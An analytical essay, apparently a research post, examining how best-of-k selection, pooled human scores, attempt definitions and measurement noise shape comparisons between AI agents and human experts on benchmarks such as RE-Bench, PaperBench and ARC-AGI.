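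Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents to write follow-up papers to 15 scientific papers, in directions that the original scientists had proposed, with no time limit. For each agent, they checked whether its longer runs met more of the scientists' requirements. They measured this with Somers' D, which is 1 if the longer run always does better, −1 if it always does worse and 0 if there is no link. The result was −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.14.

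This is weak evidence against giving agents more time. Each agent's runs were on different papers, and a harder paper can take longer and lead to a worse result, which would hide any benefit from the extra hours. The agents also decided when to stop. A proper test would give the same agent the same task with different time limits.

The evidence from Brilliantov and colleagues favors long sessions over fresh starts for strong agents in 2026, at least when the total time is a day. An evaluator who still splits eight hours into sixteen runs because that worked in 2024 may now be limiting the agent's performance.

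## Is one long human attempt already a best-of-several?

In one long session, an expert or an agent can try an idea, score it, and keep or drop it without starting over. On RE-Bench, for example, someone speeding up graphics-processor code can test one approach, see from the score that it barely helps, test several others and hand in the fastest version. *Internal exploration* means the alternatives that a person or agent tries, scores and discards within one attempt. An expert who scores eight alternatives in eight hours has in a sense already produced a best-of-8. On this view, comparing that expert with an agent's best-of-16 is fair, because both sides had the same number of hours and the same live score, and both picked their best work.

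The expert also selects among several tries, but the two kinds of selection may not be equally useful. The expert's tries all rely on one reading of the task and usually build on code from the first few hours. If the expert misjudges early what makes the code slow, every later try may suffer, whereas a fresh agent run doesn't inherit the previous run's mistakes.

The expert also has an advantage, because they can use what they learned from their first three tries in the fourth. The host of The Cognitive Revolution pointed out to Neev Parikh that an evaluator can reset a machine but not a person's memory. Agents explore within their runs too, so best-of-16 adds a second round of selection to any that each run has already done.

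### What eight linked tries are worth

A simple model gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose an attempt contains m tries, and the score of each try has the same mean and the same standard deviation (SD). Part of the variation is common to the whole attempt, such as the person's skill and early choices. The rest belongs to the individual try. If any two tries in the attempt have correlation r, then

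score of try j = mean + SD × (√r · S + √(1 − r) · Zⱼ),

where S is the shared part, Zⱼ is the part that belongs to try j, and all of them are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Picking the best try means picking the largest Zⱼ. It does nothing about S, which is the same for every try. Over many attempts S averages zero, so

expected best = mean + SD × √(1 − r) × e_m,

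where e_m is the expected maximum of m independent draws from the same bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen.

With eight tries correlated at r = 0.7, the expected gain over a single try is √0.3 × 1.42, or 0.78 SD. Three independent tries would gain 0.85 SD. At the same correlation, the expert would need eleven tries to do better than three independent ones, and more than 900 to match sixteen independent ones.

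| Correlation between tries (r) | Gain from the best of eight | Independent tries with about the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 SD | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 SD | almost 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 SD | between 2 and 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 SD | fewer than 2 |

So far the model leaves out learning. Suppose now that each try is on average g standard deviations better than the one before, because the person understands the problem better or reuses working code. The expected best is then

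mean + SD × E[max over j of ((j − 1) · g + √(1 − r) · Zⱼ)].

This has no simple formula, but it is easy to calculate numerically. For eight tries with r = 0.7:

| Learning gain per try (g) | Gain from the best of eight | Independent tries with about the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 SD | between 2 and 3 |
| 0.1 | 1.20 SD | between 5 and 6 |
| 0.2 | 1.75 SD | almost 16 |
| 0.3 | 2.35 SD | about 65 |

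The long attempt overtakes eight independent runs when g is about 0.14, and sixteen when g is just above 0.2. A gain of 0.2 per try adds up to 1.4 SD over eight tries, enough to move someone from the median to about the 92nd percentile. That is substantial, but a person new to the task could plausibly improve that much in a day.

These break-even points assume that an agent's run and an expert's first try have the same average and the same spread, but in practice they differ. The agent's runs all come from one model, while the spread of the experts' scores also includes differences between people. If the agent's runs vary only half as much as the experts' tries, the best of sixteen gains 0.88 of the experts' SD. The long attempt would then match the best of sixteen with a learning gain of about 0.03 per try.

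### Did the RE-Bench experts select or learn?

Selection and learning produce different patterns over time. If an expert only picked the best of several ideas whose quality followed the same bell curve, most of the gain would come early. The second idea would add 0.56 standard deviations to the expected maximum, while the eighth would add only 0.07. Learning can keep raising the score for as long as it continues.

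On RE-Bench, the experts started slowly and then improved steadily, which looks like learning. Each extra agent run added less than the one before, which looks more like the effect of keeping the best of several tries. The experts' scores therefore probably owed more to learning and accumulated code than to a lucky try. This evidence is indirect, because someone who spends two hours reading also makes few tries in that time, so the late gains could partly reflect late starts.

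Nobody knows how many alternatives the experts tried, because METR kept score logs but no full record of their work. Scores alone are a poor guide to the number of tries, since an expert may score five small adjustments to one idea, or reject an idea after a minute's thought and never score it. The eight tries in the model are therefore an assumption, not an estimate of what the RE-Bench experts did.

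### How alike are one person's tries?

The value of r is also unknown for machine learning research. The closest measurements come from psychology, where researchers ask people the same question more than once. In a 2008 experiment, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight factual questions and then unexpectedly repeated them, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two answers was more accurate than either answer alone, especially after the three-week wait. A second guess therefore contains some new information, and perhaps more once the first has faded from memory.

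Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, tested the idea on 1.2 million guesses from competitions at a Dutch casino chain. Visitors guessed how many small objects were in a large container, with €100,000 for the closest guess, and many of them guessed more than once. Van Dolder and van den Assem divided the errors into a part that stays the same across one person's guesses and a part that changes from guess to guess, as in the model above. The constant part had about twice the variance of the changing part, which makes r about two-thirds. Their estimates for different samples imply values of r from 0.64 to 0.74, so 0.7 is a reasonable figure for this kind of guessing.

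The correlation was above 0.8 when people entered two guesses at the same time and about 0.5 when they waited several weeks. An expert who makes all the tries in one day is closer to the first case. With r = 0.8, the best of eight tries gains only 0.64 SD. But the players chose when to guess again, so the wait may not have caused the difference. Van Dolder and van den Assem also note that a preregistered replication of the earlier work found no benefit from waiting.

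Both studies average the guesses, while best-of-k keeps only the best try. Averaging removes only the part of the error that changes between guesses, so even an unlimited number of guesses by one person is worth no more than single guesses from 1/r people, or about one and a half people. The gain from picking the best try has no such ceiling. With r = 0.7, the best of twenty linked tries gains 1.02 SD, about as much as the best of four independent ones. But picking the best try requires a way to identify it, which the casino's guessers didn't have.

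Only the rough size of r carries over from these studies, and even that may not fit a research task. After a poor score, an expert can try something different, which would make the tries less alike. But an expert is likely to keep refining an idea that scores well, which would make the tries more alike.

### What happens when people get feedback?

Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010), in *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, studied people who did get feedback. They asked 33 people, none of them professional designers, to make five trial advertisements for a design magazine and then a final one. One group worked in series and received a critique after each trial. The other worked partly in parallel, making three trials before any critique and two more before the next round. Both groups had the same amount of time and feedback.

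Independent raters judged the serial group's advertisements to be more alike than the parallel group's, with an average similarity of 3.25 against 2.78 on a seven-point scale. One member of the serial group described finding a good idea and sticking with it. The parallel group's final advertisements did better, with 445 clicks per million showings against 398, and an expert rating of 24.4 out of 50 against 21.7.

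An expert working on a RE-Bench task can check the score after every change, and so is in much the same position as the serial group. The experiment therefore supports the idea that one person's successive tries resemble each other and that this can limit the result. But the evidence for the parallel group's advantage is fairly weak. During the first five days, when both groups' advertisements appeared about equally often, the parallel group received 44 clicks and the serial group 26, and one or two popular advertisements could account for much of that gap.

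The experiment also doesn't show that independent tries are better than linked ones, because the parallel group still learned from two rounds of critique. Everyone made a new advertisement at the end instead of submitting the best of their five trials, so its quality reflects what they had learned, not a gain from selection.

Murphy, Floresca and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design*, raised the same concern about the amount of iteration in the parallel condition. In their own experiment, novice engineers built physical prototypes for a competition. The parallel group could not revise between the first and second prototypes, and nobody received expert advice. The parallel group again did better and explored a wider range of designs, although participants seemed largely unaware of the benefit.

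Murphy and colleagues also review an earlier study in which people who went through several rounds of testing outperformed more experienced people who had only one. In another study, an egg-drop contest, parallel and serial work produced equally good results, probably because small accidents, such as a loose piece of tape, decided the outcome. Overall, these experiments favour starting broadly and then learning from the results, which neither a single-minded expert nor a set of isolated agent runs does fully.

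Similar tries are not necessarily a weakness. In the advertising experiment, people with some design experience made advertisements that were more alike than the novices' but also better, scoring 25.7 against 21.0. This difference is larger than the one between the serial and parallel groups. Dow and colleagues suggest that experienced people may know in advance which directions are worth pursuing. A real expert might therefore have a high r because bad ideas never reach the testing stage. In the model, this would appear as little internal exploration, but the tries would be better on average.

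### Agents select within a run too

How much an agent explores in a single run is much easier to measure. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same software for editing code and running experiments, so they differed mainly in how they decided what to try next.

Each run lasted 100 steps, and each step ran the command that scores the current code on validation data. Depending on the agent, about 73 to 89 of those steps produced a usable result. The software then picked the version with the best validation score and tested it once on hidden data, so even a single run was already a selection from many scored tries.

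Three of the agents match the ways of working discussed above fairly closely. Autoresearch changes the code, keeps the change if the validation score improves and otherwise undoes it, much as an expert with a live score might. The second version of The AI Scientist searches a tree of solutions and keeps a journal of what it has learned. The first version writes a batch of ideas at the start and pursues each without using the results of one to guide another. It is the closest of the six agents to best-of-k within a single run.

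Zou and colleagues scored each agent by its improvement over the starting code, as a fraction of the distance between the worst and best possible results. The tree search averaged 0.193, Autoresearch 0.192 and the agent with separate ideas 0.132. The agent with separate ideas found its best version at step 49 on average, while Autoresearch kept improving until step 91. This fits the model with learning, in which linked tries keep improving the result after independent ones have mostly stopped doing so.

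The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning, since the agents also differ in their prompts and other details. Another tree-search agent, AIRA, also averaged 0.132, so building on earlier results is not enough by itself. Zou and colleagues removed each agent's own code editor and some supporting software to make the comparison fair, which may have hurt some agents more than others.

The benefit of learning depends on the task. Autoresearch did best of all the agents on tasks where small changes often helped. It came sixth out of seven on tasks where most changes failed, because it discards anything that doesn't bring an immediate improvement. Zou and colleagues built one of the seven agents in response to this pattern. It works like Autoresearch until it stops improving, then branches out from several of its best versions. It had the highest average score, 0.208, but its lead of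 0.015 is small and they designed and tested it on the same 18 tasks, so the result needs confirmation on new tasks.

Variety alone didn't help. The number of distinct solution families an agent explored had almost no correlation with its final score (0.01). In the advertising experiment, the similarity of a person's designs also didn't predict how well the final one did. A low r increases the gain from selection only if the more varied tries are as good on average as the similar ones.

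### How much does a second round of selection add?

Results from Zou and colleagues suggest that taking the best of several runs can raise the score considerably, even when each run already keeps the best of about 80 tries. They ran each agent three times on every task and reported the mean and standard deviation of the three scores. On one causality task, the leading tree-search agent averaged 0.066 with a standard deviation of 0.114. Since no score can be below zero, one run must have scored about 0.2 and the other two gained almost nothing. Keeping the best of the three would have tripled the agent's score on that task.

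The same calculation works for all 18 tasks, although the mean and spread of three scores give only a range for the best score. For both leading agents, taking the best of three runs would have raised the average from about 0.19 to between 0.22 and 0.25, a larger gain than the new search strategy produced. It would also have required three times as many runs and using the hidden test score to choose among them.

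In the model, each run has its own shared part S, which a hundred steps of exploration within that run can't replace. A fresh run draws a new S, so best-of-k can help even an agent that searches well within each run.

METR's evaluation of DeepSeek-V3 selected both within and across runs, since AIDE searched among solutions within each run and METR then took the best of the runs. METR also observed that V3 sometimes repeated the same action a great many times. Repeated tries have a correlation close to 1, so selecting among them gains almost nothing. Starting a new run would have been the only reliable way to get a different approach from such a model.

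METR dropped the settings-prediction task because of lucky guesses. It considered best-of-k an unfair advantage there, because the agents wouldn't have thought to try different numbers by themselves, but repeated runs produced different guesses anyway. The same criticism applies, less strongly, to any task on which an agent gets stuck during a run and the evaluator gets around this by starting another.

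It probably applies less to agents from 2026. The experiments by Brilliantov and colleagues suggest this, because continuous sessions had a better medal rate. Those agents can explore more on their own, so their single runs are more like an expert's day.

### Where does one attempt end?

An argument in one of Becker's footnotes undermines the practice of counting attempts. He concedes that the score of a single RE-Bench run usually levels off, even when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale. But with live scores, someone could write a scaffold that starts a run, saves its result, starts another from scratch and submits whichever scored highest, all without outside help.

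Suppose this scaffold makes sixteen half-hour runs one after another. Like an expert, it takes eight hours, uses one machine and submits one solution. An evaluator who looks only at the start and finish would count one attempt, while one who makes the same sixteen runs by hand would count sixteen, although the work and the final score are identical. Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that METR thinks of the half-hour runs as separate, but that it was also fine to regard them as sixteen episodes of one eight-hour run.

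Selection can happen on an even smaller scale. For its general autonomy tests, METR used a scaffold called Triframe, which had the model write six possible commands at each step, rate them and carry out the one with the highest rating. The model wrote three of the six without following its current plan, to make the options more varied. Choosing among these commands serves the same purpose as choosing among several attempts, although the commands are not themselves attempts.

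What counts as one attempt is therefore largely a convention, which weakens one common argument for giving agents and experts the same number of attempts. If the objection is simply that the agent had sixteen tries and the expert had one, the agent's developer can run all sixteen in a loop and count the loop as one attempt. This would satisfy a rule of "one attempt each" without changing the result. To have any effect, the rule would also have to forbid restarting within an attempt, and that would be hard to justify for agents while experts can abandon a bad idea and begin again.

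The convention has limits, since the loop needs an environment that the agent can restore. When a failed try deletes data or uses up a scarce sample, the task determines what counts as an attempt, and it makes sense to give the human and the agent the same number of attempts.

Elsewhere, giving the human side more attempts needs a reason other than matching the number of attempts. One reason, according to the model, is that a second expert would add more than further tries by the first. With r = 0.7, eight more tries by the same expert would raise the expected best by only 0.19 SD if the expert learns nothing along the way. A second expert with eight tries would raise it by about 0.5 SD, because that person brings different skills and makes different early choices, though this would take another eight hours.

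## What changes when the experts also get several attempts?

METR's curve for the experts on RE-Bench runs to 64 hours, although no expert worked on a task for longer than eight. METR extended the curve by applying best-of-k to the experts too. It counts the best of two different experts' eight-hour attempts as 16 hours of human work, the best of four as 32 hours and the best of eight as 64 hours. A *pooled human score* is the best score achieved by any of several people.

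### How METR reaches 64 human hours

METR resamples the experts' attempts the same way it resamples the agents' runs. In the example Neev Parikh gave on The Cognitive Revolution, six people have done the same task, and METR repeatedly draws two of their attempts to get a 16-hour score.

The pools of people are small, with METR's 71 attempts spread over seven tasks, or about ten per task. Ten people make 45 pairs, which is enough for a reasonable 16-hour score. For a 64-hour score, METR has to draw eight people out of about ten, and 80% of such draws include the top scorer. The result therefore depends mostly on the one or two best attempts at each task. If the same person can be drawn more than once, eight draws contain fewer than six different people on average, and the score will tend to be too low.

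The agents' scores at long budgets may also depend on small pools of runs. METR reports at least seven runs per task for DeepSeek-R1, slightly more than for V3.

Pooling the experts also leaves the number of attempts unequal. At 32 total hours, the experts have four attempts and an agent working in half-hour runs has 64.

### Does the experts' lead grow?

The experts did better relative to the agents as the time budget grew. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of its yearly survey of AI, reports that the top agents scored four times as high as the experts at two hours, while the experts scored twice as high as the agents at 32 hours. The chapter's summary describes this as human performance overtaking AI as the time budget increases, from which a reader could easily and mistakenly conclude that each expert had worked for 32 hours.

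Stanford HAI's summary gives ratios but no scores. We can estimate the scores roughly, because the best agent averaged about 0.6 with 64 hours and the agents gained a similar amount from each doubling of their time. The best agent should then have scored near 0.4 at eight hours and a little over 0.5 at 32. The experts' score at 32 hours would be twice that, or slightly more than 1, which is about the level of METR's reference solution. On these estimates, the experts' lead grew from roughly 0.25 at eight hours to more than 0.5 at 32.

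In METR's 2024 results, pooling the experts' attempts changes the size of their lead but not who is ahead, because the average score for a single eight-hour expert attempt was already above the best agent's 64-hour score. If the best agent had kept improving at the same rate, it would have passed 0.64 at about 128 hours, and pooling would then have started to affect who was ahead.

The host of The Cognitive Revolution noticed that the experts' curve seemed to bend downward at the longest budgets, and guessed that they were nearing the best possible scores. That may be right, but best-of-k would produce a bend like this even if they weren't. If the experts' scores follow a bell curve, the second expert adds more to the expected best score than the third and fourth together, and those two add more than the next four. The bend could also be noise. Becker points to a similar case in an early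 RE-Bench graph for agents, where a slight leveling off between 12 and 20 samples disappeared as METR collected more data.

### What pooling does to a percentile

Pooling also changes what a percentile means. METR put R1 at the 28th percentile for 16 hours per task, and it matters whether that ranking is against single experts or the better of two.

Suppose that an agent's score is higher than a share q of single expert attempts. The score beats the better of two experts only if it beats both of them. If METR draws the two independently, the chance of this is

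q × q = q².

A score at the 28th percentile of single attempts is therefore only at the 8th percentile of pairs. A score at the 28th percentile of pairs is at the 53rd percentile of single attempts, since √0.28 ≈ 0.53. R1's score was either well below the typical expert's eight-hour score or slightly above it.

The lower figure is much more plausible. METR found R1 only marginally better than DeepSeek-V3, which had reached the 24th percentile with eight hours. Doubling the time budget would hardly have moved R1 past the middle of the range, so METR probably used single attempts.

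The effect grows with the size of the pool. An agent that beats a randomly chosen expert half the time beats the best of four only one time in 16, and the best of eight one time in 256.

### What can "32 human hours" mean?

The phrase has at least three possible meanings:

- Four experts work separately for eight hours each, and the best result counts.
- One expert works for eight hours, throws everything away and starts again, four times in all, and the best result counts.
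- One expert keeps working on the same solution for 32 hours.

METR measured only what four separate experts can do, but its explanations of the method fit the other two meanings better. Parikh defended best-of-k as a sensible way for one person to spend 64 hours: work for eight, delete everything, start again, and keep the best result at the end. He acknowledged that the scores came from different people, whom METR treats as stand-ins for one "representative human". In its DeepSeek reports, METR writes that it pools attempts to simulate "what a human could accomplish" in the longer time, which most readers would take to mean one person who keeps working.

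In both reports, METR lists as a limitation that best-of-k "might not accurately represent" how well people would do with more time. METR doesn't predict whether the pooled scores are too high or too low, and there are good reasons to expect either.

The pooled score could be too high because choosing among people also selects for talent and background. Parikh said the best performers generally came from METR's professional contacts, including engineers with experience at leading AI companies, and that people hired through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, tended to do slightly worse. A draw of four people has a good chance of including someone especially well suited to the task, whereas one person who starts over four times has the same training and experience every time.

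It could be too low because four separate experts can't build on each other's work. Each spends about two hours getting oriented, which uses eight of the 32 hours and leaves each expert six to make progress. Someone who works for 32 hours gets oriented once and has about 30 hours left. That person can also plan differently, for example by spending the first day on tools that make every later experiment faster. METR's experts had no reason to do so because they were working towards scores at two and eight hours.

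### Is there evidence about longer human work?

By the same rough estimate as before, the best agents scored at most about 0.3 at two hours. The experts scored a quarter of that, so they averaged less than 0.1. Six more hours of work on the same solution raised their average to 0.64. Taking the best of four experts' two-hour scores would also use eight hours of work in total, but it would reach 0.64 only if those scores had a standard deviation of more than 0.5, which is hard to imagine when most of the experts were still reading.

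Between two and eight hours, giving the experts more time almost certainly helped much more than adding more experts. The advantage was probably smaller between eight and 32 hours. At two hours the experts had only just got oriented and had nearly all of the easy progress ahead of them, but by eight hours they had made much of that progress.

RE-Bench's reference solutions are the closest thing in the benchmark to one person working well past eight hours. They score 1, while the average expert attempt scores 0.64. The difference is consistent with large gains from further work, but METR's reports don't give the number of hours spent on the reference solutions. Whoever made them may also have been better than the average participant, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the person from that of the time.

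PaperBench is an OpenAI benchmark in which agents try to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch. According to Becker, people with machine learning PhDs scored about twice as high as the best agent in the original results, but they had four times the agent's time budget and their score was the best of three attempts. If the fourfold budget applied to each attempt, the people had twelve times the agent's total time. Becker considers the difference in time perhaps reasonable for April 2025, when the most capable models stopped improving after a few hours, but expects models from April 2026 to make better use of a larger budget. The result shows that people can do well at long research tasks, but not how much of their lead came from working longer and how much from having three attempts.

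One of the NanoGPT speedrun contributors whom METR interviewed has set 18 records, which suggests that experienced people can keep improving the same program for a long time. But contributors build on the current record, so their results don't show what one person would achieve by starting again, or how a RE-Bench score would rise after the first day.

### An invented example

Some invented numbers show how far apart the pooled score and the score of one expert starting over could be. Suppose that experts average 0.64 on a task and that each score has two sources of variation:

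score = 0.64 + 0.30 × A + 0.20 × L.

A is the expert's ability at this task, which stays the same across attempts, and L is luck, which changes with every attempt. Both are independent draws from the bell curve used in the model of linked tries, so the SD is 0.30 between experts and 0.20 between attempts by the same expert.

When the attempts come from different experts, ability and luck both vary. Their combined SD is √(0.30² + 0.20²) = 0.36, so

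expected best of k experts = 0.64 + 0.36 × e_k,

where e_k is the expected maximum of k draws, as before (1.03 for four). When one expert makes all the attempts, A is the same each time and only luck varies. Averaged over experts,

expected best of k attempts by one expert = 0.64 + 0.20 × e_k.

| Total human time | Best of several experts | Best by one expert, no learning | Learning per attempt that closes the gap |
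|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.64 | 0.64 | – |
| 16 hours | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 32 hours | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 64 hours | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.05 |

With 32 hours, four experts score 1.01 and one expert scores 0.85. Treating the pool as one representative person therefore adds 0.16 to the human score. Two experts with 16 hours between them do about as well as one expert with 32.

The table's third column assumes that the expert forgets everything between attempts, which real people don't. The last column shows how much each attempt would have to improve on the previous one, on average, for one expert to match the pool, which is 0.09 for four attempts. Someone starting a second time already understands the task and has seen which ideas failed, so that gain seems quite likely. In this example, a real expert who started over four times might do better than four different experts with one attempt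 each.

The overall spread of 0.36 is realistic, since it gives four experts a score close to the one estimated above from Stanford HAI's ratio. The division into ability and luck is a guess, which attributes 69% of the variance to ability, about the same as the constant part of people's guesses in the Dutch casino competitions. If the two SDs were swapped, with 0.20 between experts and 0.30 within one, four experts would still reach 1.01, but one expert would reach 0.95 without any learning. The pool would then be a fairly good substitute for one person starting over.

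METR's data can't settle this, because at most ten of the 71 attempts were by someone who had already taken part, possibly on a different task. A better design would give each person several different tasks of the same kind and check how consistently the same people do well. Having people repeat the same task wouldn't be enough, because they would remember it.

### Talent lasts and luck does not

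The best of four experts and the best of four agent runs also differ in the score to expect from a repeat attempt. In the example, the winning expert scores 0.37 above the average. Ability accounts for 69% of the variance, so on average it also accounts for 69% of this lead, or 0.26, and luck accounts for the other 0.11. If the winner could repeat the task with no memory of it, the expected score would be 0.90.

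Repeated runs of one model under the same conditions differ only by chance. If the model's runs average 0.64 in the long run and the best of four scores 0.85, the expected score of the next run is still 0.64. The user has a good solution to this task but hasn't learned how to make the next run better.

An organization that tries out four experts can keep the best one. The trial takes 32 hours, but on later tasks of the same kind that expert could be expected to score about 0.90 in eight hours. An agent that depends on best-of-k must repeat all of its runs for every new task. How much this favors people depends on whether ability carries over from one task to the next. RE-Bench's tasks are so varied that the best person on one may well be ordinary on another.

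### Is a pool of experts a fair match for one model?

One objection is that a pooled score changes the question from whether a model is as good as an expert to whether it is as good as the best of several. Suppose a model is as able as the average expert in the example, and its runs vary by the same 0.20 as one expert's attempts. With one attempt each, the two sides tie. With four each, the same model scores 0.85 and the pool scores 1.01. To tie with the pool, a model would have to be as able as the 62nd-percentile expert when each side has two attempts, the 71st with four and the 78th with eight. An equal-attempts comparison is therefore biased against the model if the human attempts come from different people.

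RE-Bench also had the opposite imbalance, because the agents made many more attempts than the experts in the same total time. The two effects partly offset each other, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out completely.

Defenders of the pooled score can reply that organizations do hire several people. A company that needs the fastest possible code doesn't have to accept an average engineer's work, and if it can afford four engineers, it needs to know whether an agent can replace what the four would produce. On this view, differences between people are a real advantage of human labor, and a score that removed them would understate what people can do.

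This reply is convincing if the employer could hire and pay all four people, but it is less convincing as a defense of METR's particular calculation. A company with four engineers would rarely have them solve the same problem separately and then discard three of the solutions. The engineers would talk to each other, divide the work and combine their best ideas, as a METR staff member did to improve on the best graphics-processor solution. A cooperating team might do better than the best of four people working alone, so the pooled score could underestimate what the company gets for its money.

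The reply also applies to agents, since a laboratory can use several models as easily as it can hire several people, and probably more easily. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview performed differently on individual RE-Bench tasks, as discussed in the interview with Parikh. Splitting 32 hours between them and keeping the best result would give the AI side some of the variety that the human side gets from having four experts. METR reports each model's results separately, so its comparison is between a varied group of people and one model at a time. It could calculate a pooled AI score from its existing runs by drawing half from each model.

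## What happens when only one side has its best attempt picked?

METR applied best-of-k to both the experts and the agents, though with different numbers of attempts. Several well-known studies keep the best attempt only for people or only for agents, so the gap they measure includes an advantage for that side.

### When can an evaluator fairly keep the best attempt?

Neev Parikh gave two conditions in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution. The person or agent must be able to see the score during the task, and the environment must be easy to reset.

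On RE-Bench, an agent with sixteen solutions could check them all with the scoring command, so an evaluator who picks the highest-scoring one does only what the agent could have done itself. On a task without such a command, the agent needs a substitute, such as tests it writes or an estimate of its own chance of success. Parikh thought this would be hard in general, and he wasn't sure how many tasks come with a true score.

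RE-Bench tasks meet the second condition because they are mostly self-contained code, which METR can wipe and restore. But if an agent emails a customer, starting a new run doesn't undo the email.

When the score is hidden from whoever is doing the task, an evaluator can still use it to pick the best attempt, which is called oracle selection. This shows that at least one attempt produced a good solution, but not that anyone doing the task could have identified which one.

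For example, METR dropped the scaling-law task, in which an agent has to predict the best settings for a large training run, because of lucky guesses. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) notes that RE-Bench provides a scoring function for most of its tasks. The scaling-law task is presumably an exception, since a live score would let an agent find the settings by trial and error.

If a guess has a one-in-eight chance of landing close to the right settings, at least one of sixteen guesses will be close 88% of the time. An expert who reasons carefully and gets close in half of all attempts would lose to those sixteen guesses, even though the agent doesn't know which of them is right. METR kept best-of-k and dropped the task, though it could have kept the task and scored a single run.

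Lucky guesses are less of a problem when the answers are hard to guess. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), the research organization Epoch AI counts a mathematics problem as within reach if any model has ever solved it. Epoch AI points out that this works only where random guessing scores about zero. FrontierMath's answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a correct answer is good evidence that the model used the right approach.

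### How noise inflates the best score

Even a visible score can mislead if it is noisy. For example, the same program may run a little faster on one occasion than on another. An evaluator who keeps the highest of many scores tends to keep one that happened to be measured too high.

Suppose an agent's solutions vary in true quality with an SD of 0.1 on the RE-Bench scale, and measurement error also has an SD of 0.1. Both are normally distributed and independent. The measured scores then have an SD of √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.141. The highest of sixteen scores is on average 1.77 SDs above the mean, so best-of-16 appears to gain 0.25. But error accounts for half of the variance in the measured scores, and therefore for half of this gain on average, so the chosen solution is on average only 0.125 better than a typical one.

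With a true SD of T and a noise SD of N, the two gains are

apparent gain = e_k × √(T² + N²)

real gain = e_k × T² / √(T² + N²),

where e_k is again the expected maximum of k draws from a standard bell curve. For sixteen attempts and a true SD of 0.1:

| Noise (SD) | Apparent gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| 0.05 | 0.197 | 0.158 |
| 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.395 | 0.079 |

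More measurement noise raises the best-of-16 score but makes best-of-16 less useful. If the evaluator measures an expert's single attempt once, the error is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. An agent whose typical run is exactly as good as the expert's would therefore appear to lead by 0.25 on best-of-16, with half of that lead due to measurement error.

The evaluator can remove the part of the advantage that comes from measurement error by measuring the winning solution again and reporting only the new score, because the error in the first measurement doesn't carry over to the second. The advantage from a lucky attempt remains, because a program that is really fast will still be fast when measured again.

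### The best of three people against an average agent

In PaperBench, people and agents had the same number of attempts at reproducing each paper, but OpenAI picked the best attempt only for the people. It graded each attempt against a rubric, a detailed list of requirements that neither side could see. The eight people had a PhD in machine learning or were working towards one. OpenAI assigned them to the papers they felt most confident about and collected three independent human attempts at each of four papers.

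The participants worked part-time. After a week, OpenAI graded the three attempts at each paper and let only the best one continue, for up to three more weeks. On three of the four papers, these chosen attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 model averaged 26.6%. (The attempt at the fourth paper ended after 24 hours.) OpenAI also ran o1 three times on each paper, but reported the average of those runs, not the best one.

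The people would probably still have led o1, but by less, if OpenAI had also picked the best of three o1 runs on each paper. Starace and colleagues list the scores of three separate 12-hour runs of o1 on each of the benchmark's 20 papers. The runs average 24.4%, and the best run on each paper averages 29.8%. If picking the best run added the same 5.4 points on the three papers in the human comparison, o1 would reach 32%, still nine points behind. Picking added about 12 points on average on the three papers where it helped o1 most, and a gain that large would bring o1 to roughly 38%, still behind the people.

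Comparing averages on both sides is harder. The two weaker attempts at each paper stopped after the first week, so there is probably no 48-hour score for a typical participant. The best of three attempts is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so selection could explain the whole 14.8-point gap only if the participants' scores had a standard deviation of at least 17.5 points. This is possible, but it would be a very wide spread for scores that average less than 30%. OpenAI also picked the winners after one week, and the leader at that point may not have gone on to score highest, which would make the effect of selection smaller. The average participant was therefore probably ahead of o1 too, though perhaps by only a few points.

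PaperBench fails Parikh's first condition because participants cannot see the rubric, so they don't know whose attempt is best. OpenAI picked the best attempt using information the participants lacked. The grading is also noisy because OpenAI's main grader is a language model whose answers can vary from one occasion to the next, so part of a winner's lead could be grading error.

The difference in time budgets matters less than it seems. Becker's fourfold difference applies to the standard 12-hour agent runs, but OpenAI also let o1 work for 36 hours on the papers that people had attempted. o1's score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day. These results are for a model from December 2024 and don't show how an agent from 2026 would compare.

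### What does "humans solve 100%" mean?

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles made of colored grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public, who solved 62% of the grids they attempted. The researchers kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved some or all of it within their first two tries.

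In the finished set, people solved 66% of the grids they attempted, or 75% when averaged over puzzles. The human score may also be given as 100%, because each puzzle was solved by at least two people. The designers guaranteed this figure by removing the puzzles that fewer than two people had solved. It also depends on how many people tried each puzzle, which ranged from two to ten according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

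In May 2025 the best models scored 3%, well below both the average person's 66% and the 100% baseline, which counts a puzzle as solved if two people in the pool solved it. The choice of baseline matters once a model scores between the two, since a model that solved 80% of the grids would beat the average person but fall 20 points short of the 100% baseline.

Models have already reached this range on the older and easier ARC-AGI-1. Two people originally attempted its private puzzles. They scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every puzzle. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reports that the model of that name scored 97.5%. The model therefore did about as well as either person alone and slightly worse than the two combined, though the people and the model may have had different subsets of the puzzles.

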